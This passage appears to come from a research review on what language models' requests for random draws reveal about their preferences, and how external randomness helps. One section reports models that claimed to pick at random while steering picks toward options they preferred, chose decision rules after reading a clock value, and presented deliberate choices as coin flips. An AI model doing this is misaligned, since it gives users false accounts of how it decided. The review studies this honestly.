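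Allowing other answers recovers some of this information. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" as well. When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 percent of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", which could mean that it had no ranking or that it needed more information.

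A forced choice can turn stated equality into a ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when it was offered a neutral answer, but favoured some countries over others when it was not. The neutral answer may be a trained response to a sensitive question, so it does not prove that the model was indifferent. However, averaging over forced choices would not have revealed that the model gave a neutral answer when it could.

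Models may also rank two options when the correct answer is that they cannot be ranked. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences and asked them to compare bundles of items that those preferences left unranked. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. They tended to use a lexicographic rule, which decides a comparison by the most important difference. The paper tested reasoning about preferences supplied in the prompt, not the models' own, but it shows that a model can use a rule to fill in a missing ranking even when it isn't forced to choose.

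## Supposedly random picks that follow the model's preferences

Most of the skews described so far come from habits unrelated to what the options are, such as answering "heads" or picking whatever the prompt lists first. A model's supposedly random picks can also lean towards the option it rates higher. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking models to settle a group of friends' weekend plans.

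### Scores and random picks for 100 activities

The researchers listed 100 things the friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles. Some were ordinary, such as a hike or a museum visit, and others were controversial, such as a bear hunt or a political rally. Each model scored every activity 20 times across five wordings, from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong liking), and the researchers averaged the scores.

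In new conversations, the model then received 10,000 randomly drawn pairs of activities. The user said the friends could not agree and asked the model to pick one activity completely at random. One version of the prompt included the sentence "Don't factor in any preferences, just random." Because the friends were split, nothing in the prompt showed which answer would please them.

An activity's selection rate is the share of its pairs in which the model picked it. Each activity appeared in about 200 pairs, so fair coin flips would typically give it a rate within 3.5 points of 50 percent. Betley and colleagues measure bias as the correlation between average score and selection rate across the 100 activities. A correlation of 1 means the rates rise with the scores in a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. With this many activities, chance alone often produces correlations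 of up to about 0.2 in either direction.

The habits described earlier have little effect on this measure. For example, a model that always picked the first-listed activity would have a correlation near zero. A low correlation therefore shows that the picks did not follow the scores, but not that they were random.

A high correlation does not show that the bias is large, either. Suppose the selection rates depend only on the scores and on chance, and the scores typically move an activity's rate 5 points away from 50 percent. The correlation would then be

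5 ÷ √(5² + 3.5²) ≈ 0.82,

although a typical activity would win only about 45 or 55 percent of its pairs.

The researchers estimate the size of the bias from p, the share of picks that go to the higher-scored activity. They infer that a share 2 × (p − 0.5) of the picks were biased. If the higher-scored activity is picked 70 percent of the time, the estimate is 40 percent. Those biased picks all go to the higher-scored activity, and the other 60 percent split evenly, which adds 30 percent and brings its total to 70. The calculation cannot identify which individual picks were biased.

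### Results with a clock and a coin

The models made their picks under three conditions. In one, they had no tools. In another, they could call a function that returned the current time, and in the third a function that flipped a fair coin. The table shows the correlation between scores and selection rates:

| Model and reasoning setting | No tool | Clock | Coin function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
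| GPT-5.5, high | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without a tool, every model in the table favoured the activities it had scored higher. The clock reduced the correlation for GPT-5.5 but barely changed it for Gemini. With the coin function, all five correlations were small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at the maximum reasoning setting.

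More reasoning also reduced the bias of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at lower settings. Without a tool, Opus 4.8 wrote out reasoning before 66 percent of its replies at the lowest setting and 99 percent at the highest. But replies were about equally biased with and without reasoning, so the presence of reasoning alone does not explain the trend. Betley and colleagues suggest models may intend to pick fairly but need enough reasoning to correct a bias. In Foster's test with stated odds, by contrast, reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3.8's error.

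### Choosing the rule after reading the clock

The clock function returned the time in seconds with six decimal places, for example 1780522734.846206. The last digit changes too quickly for a model to predict, so a model could use the clock as a fair coin by deciding beforehand that an even last digit means the first option and an odd one means the second.

GPT-5.5 called the clock in every reply, but its picks still followed its scores. It often read the time before deciding which readings would select which activity, so it could choose a rule that produced the activity it had scored higher.

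Claude Opus 4.7 did the same with a climb up Mount Baldy, near Los Angeles, and bottle service at a nightclub. It had given the climb an average score of 73 and the nightclub 20.5. In one conversation, it read the clock, decided that an even number meant option 1, and picked Mount Baldy. In another, the same rule would have selected the nightclub, so the model used a different rule and picked Mount Baldy again. Each conversation looks fair on its own because the pick follows from the clock reading and the rule, so the problem appears only when the two are compared.

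Two reasonable-sounding rules can select different options from the same reading. If even means option 1 and odd means option 2, the last digit of 1780522734.846206, which is 6, selects option 1, but the sum of all its digits, which is 65, selects option 2.

Even a little freedom to change rules produces a large bias. Suppose each rule is fair by itself, and the model tries a second one whenever the first selects the activity it likes less. Its favourite then wins

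1 − ½ × ½ = 75%

of the time, and with three rules it wins 87.5 percent. A model that simply reverses the meaning of odd and even after seeing the number can get its favourite every time.

Stating the rule before the draw removes this freedom only if the model follows the rule. Betley and colleagues found that models occasionally announced a rule in advance and then subtly changed it when the reading selected the other activity.

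A coin allows the same trick in principle, since heads can stand for either activity. But people usually assign heads to the first option and tails to the second. The researchers suggest that this custom gives the model a default rule, while a clock reading has no obvious one. A model that called heads and then gave the friends option 2 would visibly break the custom.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of custom, because a coin also differs from a clock reading in having only two results, while the reading contains many digits that a rule could use. The explanation still fits Foster's finding that Gemma 4 often reversed its rule at equal odds but rarely at unequal ones. The reversals caused no visible bias, perhaps because the options were bare letters and the model had no preference between them.

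### How the models describe their picks

Betley and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify how each model explained its picks, both in its reasoning and in its reply to the user. The reasoning rarely attributed the pick to a preference. It usually described the pick as random, or included a caveat that a language model cannot be truly random but would try. The replies almost never acknowledged any influence. The researchers also found many cases in which a model deliberately chose one activity in its reasoning, then presented the pick as random in its reply.

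For these models, the companies usually provide only summaries of the reasoning. The researchers also examined the full reasoning from runs of Claude Opus 4.8 without a tool. The full reasoning contained warnings about imperfect randomness more often than the summaries did, but never an admission of choosing by preference.

The "denies bias" category is broad enough to include replies that only say "random pick" before naming an activity, and the few replies that give no method at all. The results show that the replies would mislead a user who believed them, but not that the models knew the replies were false. A model may try to pick fairly and be unable to detect its own bias. Betley and colleagues find this explanation less plausible here than in their other tasks, because the model's reasoning often contradicts its reply. They also suggest that training may have penalized admissions of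 bias.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between fishing from a pier (average score 53.25) and a day trip to a bullfight (15.5), without a tool. In its reasoning, it called bullfighting animal cruelty but also wrote that secretly rigging the pick would be dishonest. It assigned heads to fishing and tails to the bullfight, then wrote that the coin had come up heads. It then questioned the result and considered the bullfight, but remarked that it kept returning to fishing, and picked fishing. The researchers selected this example because the conflict was visible, so it is probably not typical.

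In another selected example, the same model chose between bear hunting (15.25) and a sunset drive (55.7). According to a summary of its reasoning, it would go with the drive as a pseudo-random choice. In its reply, the model told the user that it had flipped a "fair mental coin" that landed tails. The summary includes no flip, so the model may have added the coin only to explain a pick it had already made.

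### Whether the models were choosing what is best for the user

A model that steers the friends away from a bear hunt may be trying to protect them. The low-scoring activities tended to be risky, costly or polarizing, and training teaches assistants to disregard some instructions for safety reasons. Betley and colleagues therefore also asked the models to score the same 100 activities on how good each would be for the user's welfare and reputation.

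The welfare scores also predicted the picks. For GPT-5.5 at the extra-high setting without a tool, the correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the preference scores. To separate the two, the researchers calculated partial correlations. They removed the part of the selection rates that one set of scores could predict, removed the same part from the other set of scores, and checked whether what remained was still correlated:

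| Model and reasoning setting | Preference, no tool | Welfare, no tool | Preference, clock | Welfare, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

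For Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7, preference scores predicted the picks even after accounting for welfare scores, while welfare scores added almost nothing. For GPT-5.5, both scores mattered without a tool, but only preference mattered with the clock. The exception is Claude Opus 4.8, whose picks without a tool followed welfare more closely. Individual activities also help separate the two explanations. For example, models rarely picked a slaughterhouse tour with a butchery class, which had a low preference score but an average welfare score.

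The researchers conclude that preference usually explains the picks better, but they cannot rule out the welfare account because the two sets of scores are so closely related. The questions also overlapped. One of the five preference wordings was about how much the model would like the user to do the activity, so the model may have considered the user's interests when answering. Practical concerns may matter too. When Claude Opus 4.8 picked a visit to the La Brea Tar Pits over a wild pig hunt, its reasoning included the fact that the hunt was more than three hours' drive from Los Angeles.

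A model that picks by the user's welfare is still ranking the activities, so its claim to have chosen at random is misleading under either account. But a ranking of what is good for the friends would be weak evidence of which job the assistant prefers. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose on behalf of other people, while the choice between the letters and the rosters is about what the assistant itself would do.

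### What an announced draw reveals about a ranking

A skewed coin can make an assistant with no preference seem to have one. The weekend plans show that a supposed coin flip can also hide a preference. If the assistant announces a flip between the letters and the rosters, a researcher might conclude that the two jobs are incomparable. But if the assistant's picks across many pairs of jobs follow the scores it gave them elsewhere, a ranking is influencing the supposed flips, so the announcement is poor evidence that the assistant has no ranking.

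The correlation does not show that the model can rank every pair. It covers all 100 activities, and randomly drawn pairs often combine activities with very different scores, such as Mount Baldy and the nightclub, so it provides little evidence about pairs that are hard to compare. The scoring prompts also required a number for every activity, which produces a complete ranking even if the model could not otherwise compare some of them. A model with incomplete preferences could use such a score as its completion rule, and its picks would then follow the scores too.

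The users also asked for a random pick, so the experiment says nothing about why a model might suggest a coin without being asked.

A skew in a model's picks cannot be read as a ranking unless it follows scores the model stated separately. Claude Opus 4.8 leaned towards its higher-scored activities without a tool and slightly away from them with the clock. If both skews expressed preferences, access to a clock would have reversed what the model liked. A near-zero correlation between picks and scores also does not show that the model has no ranking. GPT-5.5's picks stopped following its scores when it had a coin to flip, but the scores had not changed.

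Even when a model picks certain options more often regardless of their position, the reason may have nothing to do with liking them. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied social bias by presenting models with pairs of options in both orders. The models' choices were still heavily skewed when they claimed to answer randomly or were told to do so. The researchers attribute this to hidden bias, but a model can be biased towards choosing a group without preferring it. When one of their tests asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement, models overwhelmingly chose the man. If a model gave that answer and called it random, the skew would reflect a stereotype about men.

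## Supplying randomness from outside the model

A language model doesn't have to invent its own random draw. A researcher can put a random number in the prompt, let the model run code, or give it a function that returns a draw. The model can also write a string of arbitrary characters and calculate its choice from them. This last method uses nothing from outside, but it separates the randomness from the options. The four methods get their unpredictability from different places:

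| Source | Where the unpredictability comes from | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | The researcher's generator | The model miscalculates, or chooses a rule after seeing the number |
| Code that the model runs | The starting value of the code's generator | Every run starts from the same value |
| Function that the model calls | A generator that runs outside the conversation | The model doesn't call it, or ignores the result |
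| String that the model writes | The random draw behind each token | The model keeps writing similar strings |

Gu and colleagues tested three Gemini models without any of these. They told each model to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. If the patrol chooses evenly, an attacker succeeds 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 independent calls per model, the models chose so unevenly that an attacker who knew their habits and targeted the least-inspected server would have succeeded 97 to 99.9 percent of the time.

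### Converting a supplied number

The same researchers then gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it to draw from a set. In one example, the number was 0.6394 (shortened here) and the set was red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. With seven equally likely colours, the calculation is

7 × 0.6394 ≈ 4.48,

and dropping the fraction leaves 4. Counting from zero, red is 0 and purple is 4, so the draw is purple. Put another way, each colour owns one seventh of the line from 0 to 1, and purple owns the stretch from 0.571 to 0.714.

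Uneven odds only change the widths of the stretches. If "left" has a 20 percent chance and "right" a 40 percent chance, numbers below 0.2 mean "left" and those from 0.2 to 0.6 mean "right". For an even draw between the letters and the rosters, the assistant only has to check whether the number is below 0.5.

None of these steps requires the model to be unpredictable, and models above a certain size carry them out reliably. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion parameters turned supplied numbers into digits from 0 to 9 that a statistical test could not distinguish from an even draw, while the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed. Drawing from a bell curve requires harder arithmetic, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed.

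The four models that passed the digit test had identical scores on it, as we would expect if they had all received the same numbers and converted them without mistakes.

### Why code can repeat the same draw

Using code doesn't necessarily remove the need for supplied numbers, because the random number generators built into programming languages are deterministic. Each starts from a number called a seed and calculates everything else from it, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. When the seed is 42, for example, the first number from Python's standard generator is always 0.6394, the number in the colour example.

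Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write Python code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restarts for each call. The models wrote sensible code that called Python's random functions, but the results were still heavily skewed. The researchers suspect that the sandbox set the same seed every time. If that seed were 42, a program that multiplied the first random number by seven to choose a color would pick purple in every call.

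A fixed seed could badly distort the results of a preference test. The assistant might write an otherwise fair program to choose between the two jobs, run it in 100 independent calls and get the rosters every time, and no single conversation would show the problem.

One remedy is to take the seed from the clock. When prompted to do this, Gemini 3.0 Pro reliably added the necessary line of code and drew correctly, but the two Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left that line out. Gu and colleagues warn that calls made at almost the same moment could still produce similar results.

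The other remedy, which they consider more practical, is a sampler that keeps its state between calls, so that it continues the sequence instead of restarting it. After 0.6394, the next number from seed 42 is 0.0250, which gives red.

Models can also work through a random number generator's code without running it. Gu and colleagues gave models a seed and a simple generator that multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2³¹. For a seed of 1,000, the remainder is 1,856,145,921, and its last digit, 1, is the random draw. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.3 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

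This generator would work poorly for a coin flip. Because of the numbers it uses, an even seed always gives an odd result and an odd seed always gives an even one. The researchers suggest using the call number plus a constant as the seed, which would make draws between two options alternate. If an experimenter also swapped the order of the two jobs on every other call, the same job would win every time.

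### Calling a function

A function that returns a finished draw avoids both the seeding problem and the arithmetic. With such a function, the six models in Foster's experiment followed stated odds about as closely as chance allows.

Calling a function also lets the model state which results will stand for which job before it sees one, though nothing forces it to. A number in the prompt is visible from the start, so the model can choose a rule that favors one job, as Betley and colleagues found with clock readings.

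A function that supplies randomness helps only if the model can call it correctly. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, gave DeepSeek-R1 functions for generating random numbers and strings to help it vary its answers to open-ended questions. The model often got the function name or the inputs wrong. The more recent models in Foster's study used their tool for nearly every decision when told to follow stated odds, so this may be a problem mainly for older models.

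### Strings that the model makes up

Misaki and Akiba's main proposal requires no tools. The prompt tells the model to write a complex random string and then calculate its choice from the whole string. The model usually works out the method itself. It often adds up the numerical codes that computers assign to characters and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For the string "kQ7#", the codes are 107, 81, 55 and 35, which add up to 278. With two options, the remainder is 0, which selects the first. For uneven odds, models often use a more complicated formula that weights each character by its position.

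The randomness still comes from the software that draws tokens. A long string combines many of these draws, so that each one can be quite uneven without skewing the final choice. Suppose that each character independently has an odd code 70 percent of the time, which puts it at a total variation distance of 0.2 from an even split. Misaki and Akiba's formula implies that, with two options, the distance for a sum of n characters is at most

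½ × (2 × 0.2)ⁿ.

For one character this is 0.2, for four it is about 0.013, and for eight it is about 0.0003. A character that never changes contributes a factor of 1, so it neither adds nor removes randomness.

The table shows average distances from the target over sets of 100 draws. The uneven coin had a 30 percent chance of heads:

| Model | Fair coin, ordinary prompt | Fair coin, string | Uneven coin, ordinary prompt | Uneven coin, string |
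|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.252 | 0.063 | 0.262 | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.297 | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o | 0.166 | 0.082 | 0.300 | 0.108 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.296 | 0.045 |
| Random number generator | 0.049 | – | 0.040 | – |

The gains are largest for the uneven coin. A distance of 0.300 means that GPT-4o always answered tails, the more likely side. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came close to a real random number generator.

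QwQ-32B did slightly worse on the fair coin with the string, because the skew in its strings carried over to some of the flips. Of 1,000 strings it wrote, 947 began with the character 7. In 50 replies, the model used only the code of the first character. Forty-five of those strings began with 7, and they produced 43 tails and 2 heads. If the other replies had split evenly, this shortcut would have raised the overall share of tails to about 52 percent. Misaki and Akiba report that the results were nearly ideal without these cases.

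Longer strings help only up to a point. On a harder task with nine options, DeepSeek-R1's distance fell from 0.45 with eight characters to 0.14 with about 24, close to the 0.13 of a real generator. It rose to 0.26 with about 140 characters, probably because the model made more arithmetic mistakes.

Gu and colleagues found that models asked to make up a seed for a generator favour certain seeds, which skews their draws. In one example, Qwen3-14B was asked to pick a random letter. It chose 1234 as its seed, squared it, took four digits from the middle and arrived at "m". The calculation was sound, but the same steps starting from 1234 always give "m".

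This is consistent with the gains from strings, because a model that tends to repeat the same number still has many chances to vary across a string of 24 characters. But the method depends on the strings differing between calls.

### Comparing two strings

The strings differ less than random strings would. For *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models. None of the models used the 95 available characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of them. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

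Their remedy is to have the model write two strings and compare them:

1. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. At each position, it writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code, and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 65,536, which gives a number from 0 up to 1.
4. It converts that number into the requested draw.

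With strings of only four characters, "kQ7#" and "9mA!" would give the digits 1001, which is 9 in binary. Dividing by 16 gives 0.5625.

The method relies on the two strings having the same character frequencies. Each string is then equally likely to have the higher code at a given position, even if some characters are much more common than others. Ties are the only source of bias, because they always count as 0. If two characters match with probability γ, the chance of a 1 is (1 − γ)/2, so a 2 percent chance of a match gives a 49 percent chance of a 1. Across five models, the measured share of 1s was between 48.5 and 49.4 percent.

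The researchers tested the method on five continuous distributions, such as an even draw between 0 and 1. For each point on the scale, they compared the share of draws below it with the correct share and recorded the largest gap. With 200 perfect draws, this gap exceeds 0.096 only about 5 percent of the time. Comparing two strings gave the smallest gap in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. For even draws by Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 0.72 with a direct request, 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two.

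The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the single-string method. Guo and colleagues fixed the string at 16 characters, while Misaki and Akiba got their best results with about 24. Misaki and Akiba also designed the method mainly for choices among listed options.

Most of the work in the two-string method is unnecessary for a fair coin flip. A binary number is in the lower half of its range exactly when its first digit is 0, so the result depends only on the first pair of characters after shuffling, whereas adding up the codes uses every character. In the test closest to a coin flip, Qwen3.5-9B described people for image prompts, with a target of 49.5 percent men. Men made up 22 percent with a direct request, 16 percent with one string and 52 percent with two, although the two-string version left out the shuffling.

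Shuffling matters because the strings often share the same opening. To measure the quality of the seeds alone, Guo and colleagues had a program do all the arithmetic. For even draws from Claude Opus 4.6's strings, the gap was 0.34 without shuffling and 0.14 with it. When a program also generated the strings, the gap fell to 0.055, so the model's own strings were still the main source of error.

Misaki and Akiba found the opposite for uneven odds. DeepSeek-R1 did better with its own strings than with random ones they supplied. The two results are compatible because DeepSeek-R1 had to do the arithmetic itself, and Misaki and Akiba suggest that the strings it writes are easier to work with. Supplying a random number or a finished coin flip avoids this trade-off because the model has almost nothing left to calculate.

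Calculation errors are common in the two-string method. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the character comparisons correctly in 69 to 84 percent of its attempts, depending on the distribution. These errors usually changed the overall results very little, but the outcomes were numbers that the model had no obvious reason to prefer. If the outcomes were jobs, errors could favour one of them. A model that writes its own string, chooses the formula and does the sums could bias the result towards the job it prefers at any of these steps, even unintentionally.

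### What a fair draw leaves open

Suppose that whenever the assistant has to choose between the letters and the rosters, it calls a function that returns a fair coin flip and follows the result. It then does each job half the time, and the false preference for translation that its own 85 percent coin produced disappears.

But the even split does not show why the assistant asked for a draw. The split would be the same if the jobs were tied, if they were incomparable, or if the request was only a trained phrase. The experiments with supplied numbers and strings do not show the reason either, because their prompts told the models to draw at random.

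A fair draw also does not make the assistant abide by the result. If it did the letters anyway in a quarter of the cases where the coin selected the rosters, it would do the letters

50% + ¼ × 50% = 62.5%

of the time, which would again look like a mild preference. With an outside source, though, a researcher can detect this. The function keeps its own record of each flip, so if the assistant stated its decision rule beforehand, the researcher can check every result against the job that followed. When a model only imagines a coin, there is no separate flip to check.

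## What a language model's request for a random draw can mean

People are poor at imitating coin flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite research in which people who made up sequences of coin flips started with heads more than 80 percent of the time. Those people could still sincerely suggest a coin toss. Language models can be worse at imitating flips. Llama 3 answered heads in all 660 flips that Van Koevering and Kleinberg collected at temperatures up to 1. Llama 3 is therefore a poor substitute for a coin, but this result doesn't explain why a model might ask for a coin flip.

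A model's request for a coin flip is evidence that it has no ranking of the options only if it asks more often in that case than when it prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose it asks 30 percent of the time when it has no ranking and 10 percent of the time otherwise. A request then triples the odds that it has no ranking, so a researcher who started at even odds should move to three to one, or 75 percent. If both rates were 80 percent, a request would leave the odds unchanged. Bias in the model's own coin flips doesn't affect this calculation.

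A model that has trouble producing a random draw may still understand what one is, so its request for one need not be empty. The models that Jang and colleagues tested could state the correct probabilities for draws they failed to make, and Foster's models followed stated odds closely once they had a random number tool.

A model's inability to randomize is a problem when the model carries out its own draw, or when a researcher infers preferences from how often it picks each job. Some replies also merge the request, the draw and the choice, so there is no separate request to interpret. In a sample reply that Betley and colleagues gave to their classifier, the speaker announces a random decision, picks an observatory and adds that the stars must look amazing.

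A model that predicts its flips will be unfair might also request fewer of them. That would make the absence of a request weaker evidence, without weakening the evidence from the requests the model does make.

### Exact ties and fair tie-breaks

If the letters and the rosters are exactly tied, the assistant may ask for a coin flip because it loses nothing by doing so. Adding the glossary should stop these requests.

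The assistant may instead have learned that a coin is the fair way to choose between people with equal claims. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to answer as participants in a study of kidney transplants. Two patients needed the same kidney and differed only in Patient B's history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. The models could give the kidney to Patient A or Patient B, or decide randomly. They decided randomly in 82.6 percent of trials. Among people who had answered the same question, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to Patient A and about 29 percent chose the random draw.

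The models' other answers suggest a reason. On a scale from 1 to 7, models gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that deciding by Patient B's behaviour would be unfair, and people gave it 3.9. Some models held Patient B highly responsible and still chose the draw. In most of these cases, the models acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. A model that follows a rule like this can choose a random draw even if its ranking has no gap.

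Sweetening could give a misleading result here. The researchers also varied whether Patient B had known about the health risks, and so how much Patient B was to blame. Models gave the kidney to Patient A in 24.2 percent of trials when Patient B had known, and in 7.5 percent when Patient B had neither known nor had easy access to the information. They usually chose the random draw in both cases. A researcher who thinks that less blame strengthens Patient B's claim might therefore rule out an exact tie and conclude that the patients were incomparable. But a model that gives blame no weight in deciding who gets a kidney will treat the patients as exactly tied at every level of blame.

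A researcher could separate fairness from incomparability by offering a choice in which nobody has a claim. The choice between the letters and the rosters does not qualify, because the family and the hospital may both be waiting. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how models trust and cooperate with different users, offers tasks in versions that differ only in who benefits, including one in which nobody will read the result. If the assistant stops asking for a coin in that version, fairness is a likely explanation, but removing the people who benefit may also have made the jobs easier to compare.

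The request for a coin may also be a stock phrase that has little to do with fairness. Offering the assistant two identical copies of the translation job would test this, because the copies are exactly tied and cannot be incomparable. If it asks for a coin as often when choosing between the copies as when choosing between the letters and the rosters, a habit of breaking ties with coins could explain both requests.

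Training can create such a habit. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on 3,960 decisions that people had made about kidney patients, some of which were to flip a coin. None of the models chose the coin before this training, but afterwards a substantial share of their answers were coin flips. More than 60 percent of those flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable because people disagree about such patients. Still, the models learned to choose the coin without learning reliably when people do.

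### Deference, avoidance and strategy

An assistant might suggest a coin flip to please the user. To test this, a researcher could have a user who enjoys leaving things to chance offer two jobs that the assistant can easily rank, so that incomparability would not explain a request for a coin. *Social Priors* describes the dislike of tedious work as the largest known preference in this field, so the jobs might be writing a poem and alphabetizing a long list. If the assistant asks for a coin here, but not when another user offers the same jobs, it is probably deferring to the first user's taste.

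A coin flip also lets an assistant avoid taking sides. Suppose an assistant must choose which of two rival politicians' speeches to edit, and it reliably chooses the first speech when the names are missing. If it asks for a coin flip when the names are included, the likely cause is the controversy, although the names may also introduce political values that the assistant cannot weigh against the work.

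Some models often choose a compromise when one is available. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) took dilemmas with two answers and added a compromise and a response that reframed the problem. Some models whose weights are not public chose the compromise in about half or more of their decisions. These choices are not necessarily evasive, because a compromise can be the best answer.

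In a game, a model may request a random draw because its reasoning shows that an opponent could exploit predictable play. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separated this decision from the ability to produce randomness. Two models each had seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both chose an unused horse without seeing the other's choice, and the model with the faster horse won a point. Before each move, the system drew one of the model's remaining horses at random and told the model it could use this draw. Choosing among the remaining horses at random with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy, because no opponent can beat it on average.

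Yang measured whether the models used the draws by comparing two hypotheses, one in which a model usually follows the draw and one in which it ignores it. With seven horses left, a choice that matches the draw multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by

7 × (1 − 6/7 × 0.4) = 4.6,

while any other choice multiplies them by 0.4. The 0.4 is Yang's assumption about how often a model that wants to randomize nevertheless abandons the draw. A single match is weak evidence, since a model with its own plan will match the draw one time in seven by chance, but the evidence builds up over many rounds.

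The two weaker models, GPT-4.1-mini and a version of Doubao, mostly ignored the draws whatever the prompt. The three stronger models used the draws against strong opponents when the prompt said that choosing at random was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, they went back to predictable strategies that exploited the opponent's habits. A prompt that told the Chinese story behind the game and encouraged clever tactics also led strong models to sometimes ignore the draws. The results may partly reflect deference to the prompt, because telling a model that random play is the equilibrium is close to telling it to play randomly.

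Changing the opponent can therefore identify a strategic request. If a model requests a random draw against a skilled opponent but not against a predictable one, it is probably responding to the opponent. The assistant choosing between the letters and the rosters has no opponent, so strategy is unlikely to explain its request.

### What models do when they can opt out

Many preference tests have no way to record a request for a random draw. The procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) discards every reply that names neither option, so it would discard "flip a coin". *Social Priors* lets models opt out, but it gives opting out a utility of zero, which puts it on the same scale as the tasks. A model that opted out because it could not rank two tasks would appear to consider both worse than doing neither.

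When models have a third answer, they use it at very different rates. Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip in choices between kidney patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Models rarely took it, and people took it more often. A few models chose the coin slightly more often in independent calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, always chose it in two of the comparisons where the patients differed only in how much they drank. When the researchers replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", most models still nearly always picked a patient.

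Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the earlier study's to the patients. The earlier patients differed in age and dependents, which gave the models a reason to choose between them, while the patients in the later study differed only in a way that most models refused to base a choice on. But the later study also used mostly newer models, so the patients may not explain the whole difference in results.

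They also tested whether the name of the third option mattered. Five models answered the kidney question again, four of them both with and without reasoning, which makes nine configurations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third option every time, whatever its name, and this hides much of the effect in the overall figures. Assuming equal numbers of trials, the other five configurations must have chosen it at the rates in the last column:

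| Name of the third option | All nine configurations | The five whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% | 63% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% | 60% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% | 52% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% | 26% |

In those five configurations, the models chose the third option less than half as often when it no longer promised a random draw. A wish to give both patients an equal chance would explain this drop, but a wish to avoid the decision would not, because declining also avoids it. For the two models that always chose the third option, the answers don't show whether the motive was fairness or avoidance.

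### Recognizing that options cannot be ranked

A model might have no ranking of two options but never ask for a coin flip because it doesn't recognize that the ranking is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* tested this kind of recognition using preferences supplied in the prompt.

Suppose a person likes pizza best, followed by sushi, burgers and jambalaya. Pizza and burgers together are better than sushi and jambalaya, because pizza ranks above sushi and burgers rank above jambalaya. But the ranking doesn't determine whether the person prefers pizza and jambalaya to sushi and burgers, because pizza ranks above both sushi and burgers while jambalaya ranks below both. The correct answer for that comparison is "can't decide".

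The study gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b rankings of 50 items. Some rankings were complete, some left items out and some contained ties. The models gave the correct answer for incomparable bundles in 0 to 20 percent of replies, depending on the model and the type of ranking. When one bundle was better item by item, they were right in 100 percent of replies for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and ranking type, and in 85 percent for the other.

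In at least 80 percent of replies about incomparable bundles, the models chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item. They did this even when that item was alone and the other bundle contained about 20 lower-ranked items. Few replies presented this rule as an assumption. Counting those few replies as correct raised the best model's score to only 23 percent.

The models still failed to recognize incomparable pairs when the researchers rewrote the rankings as a story about someone choosing a meal, so the abstract format did not cause the problem. GPT-5.2 recognized none of 60 such pairs, and gpt-oss-120b recognized about one.

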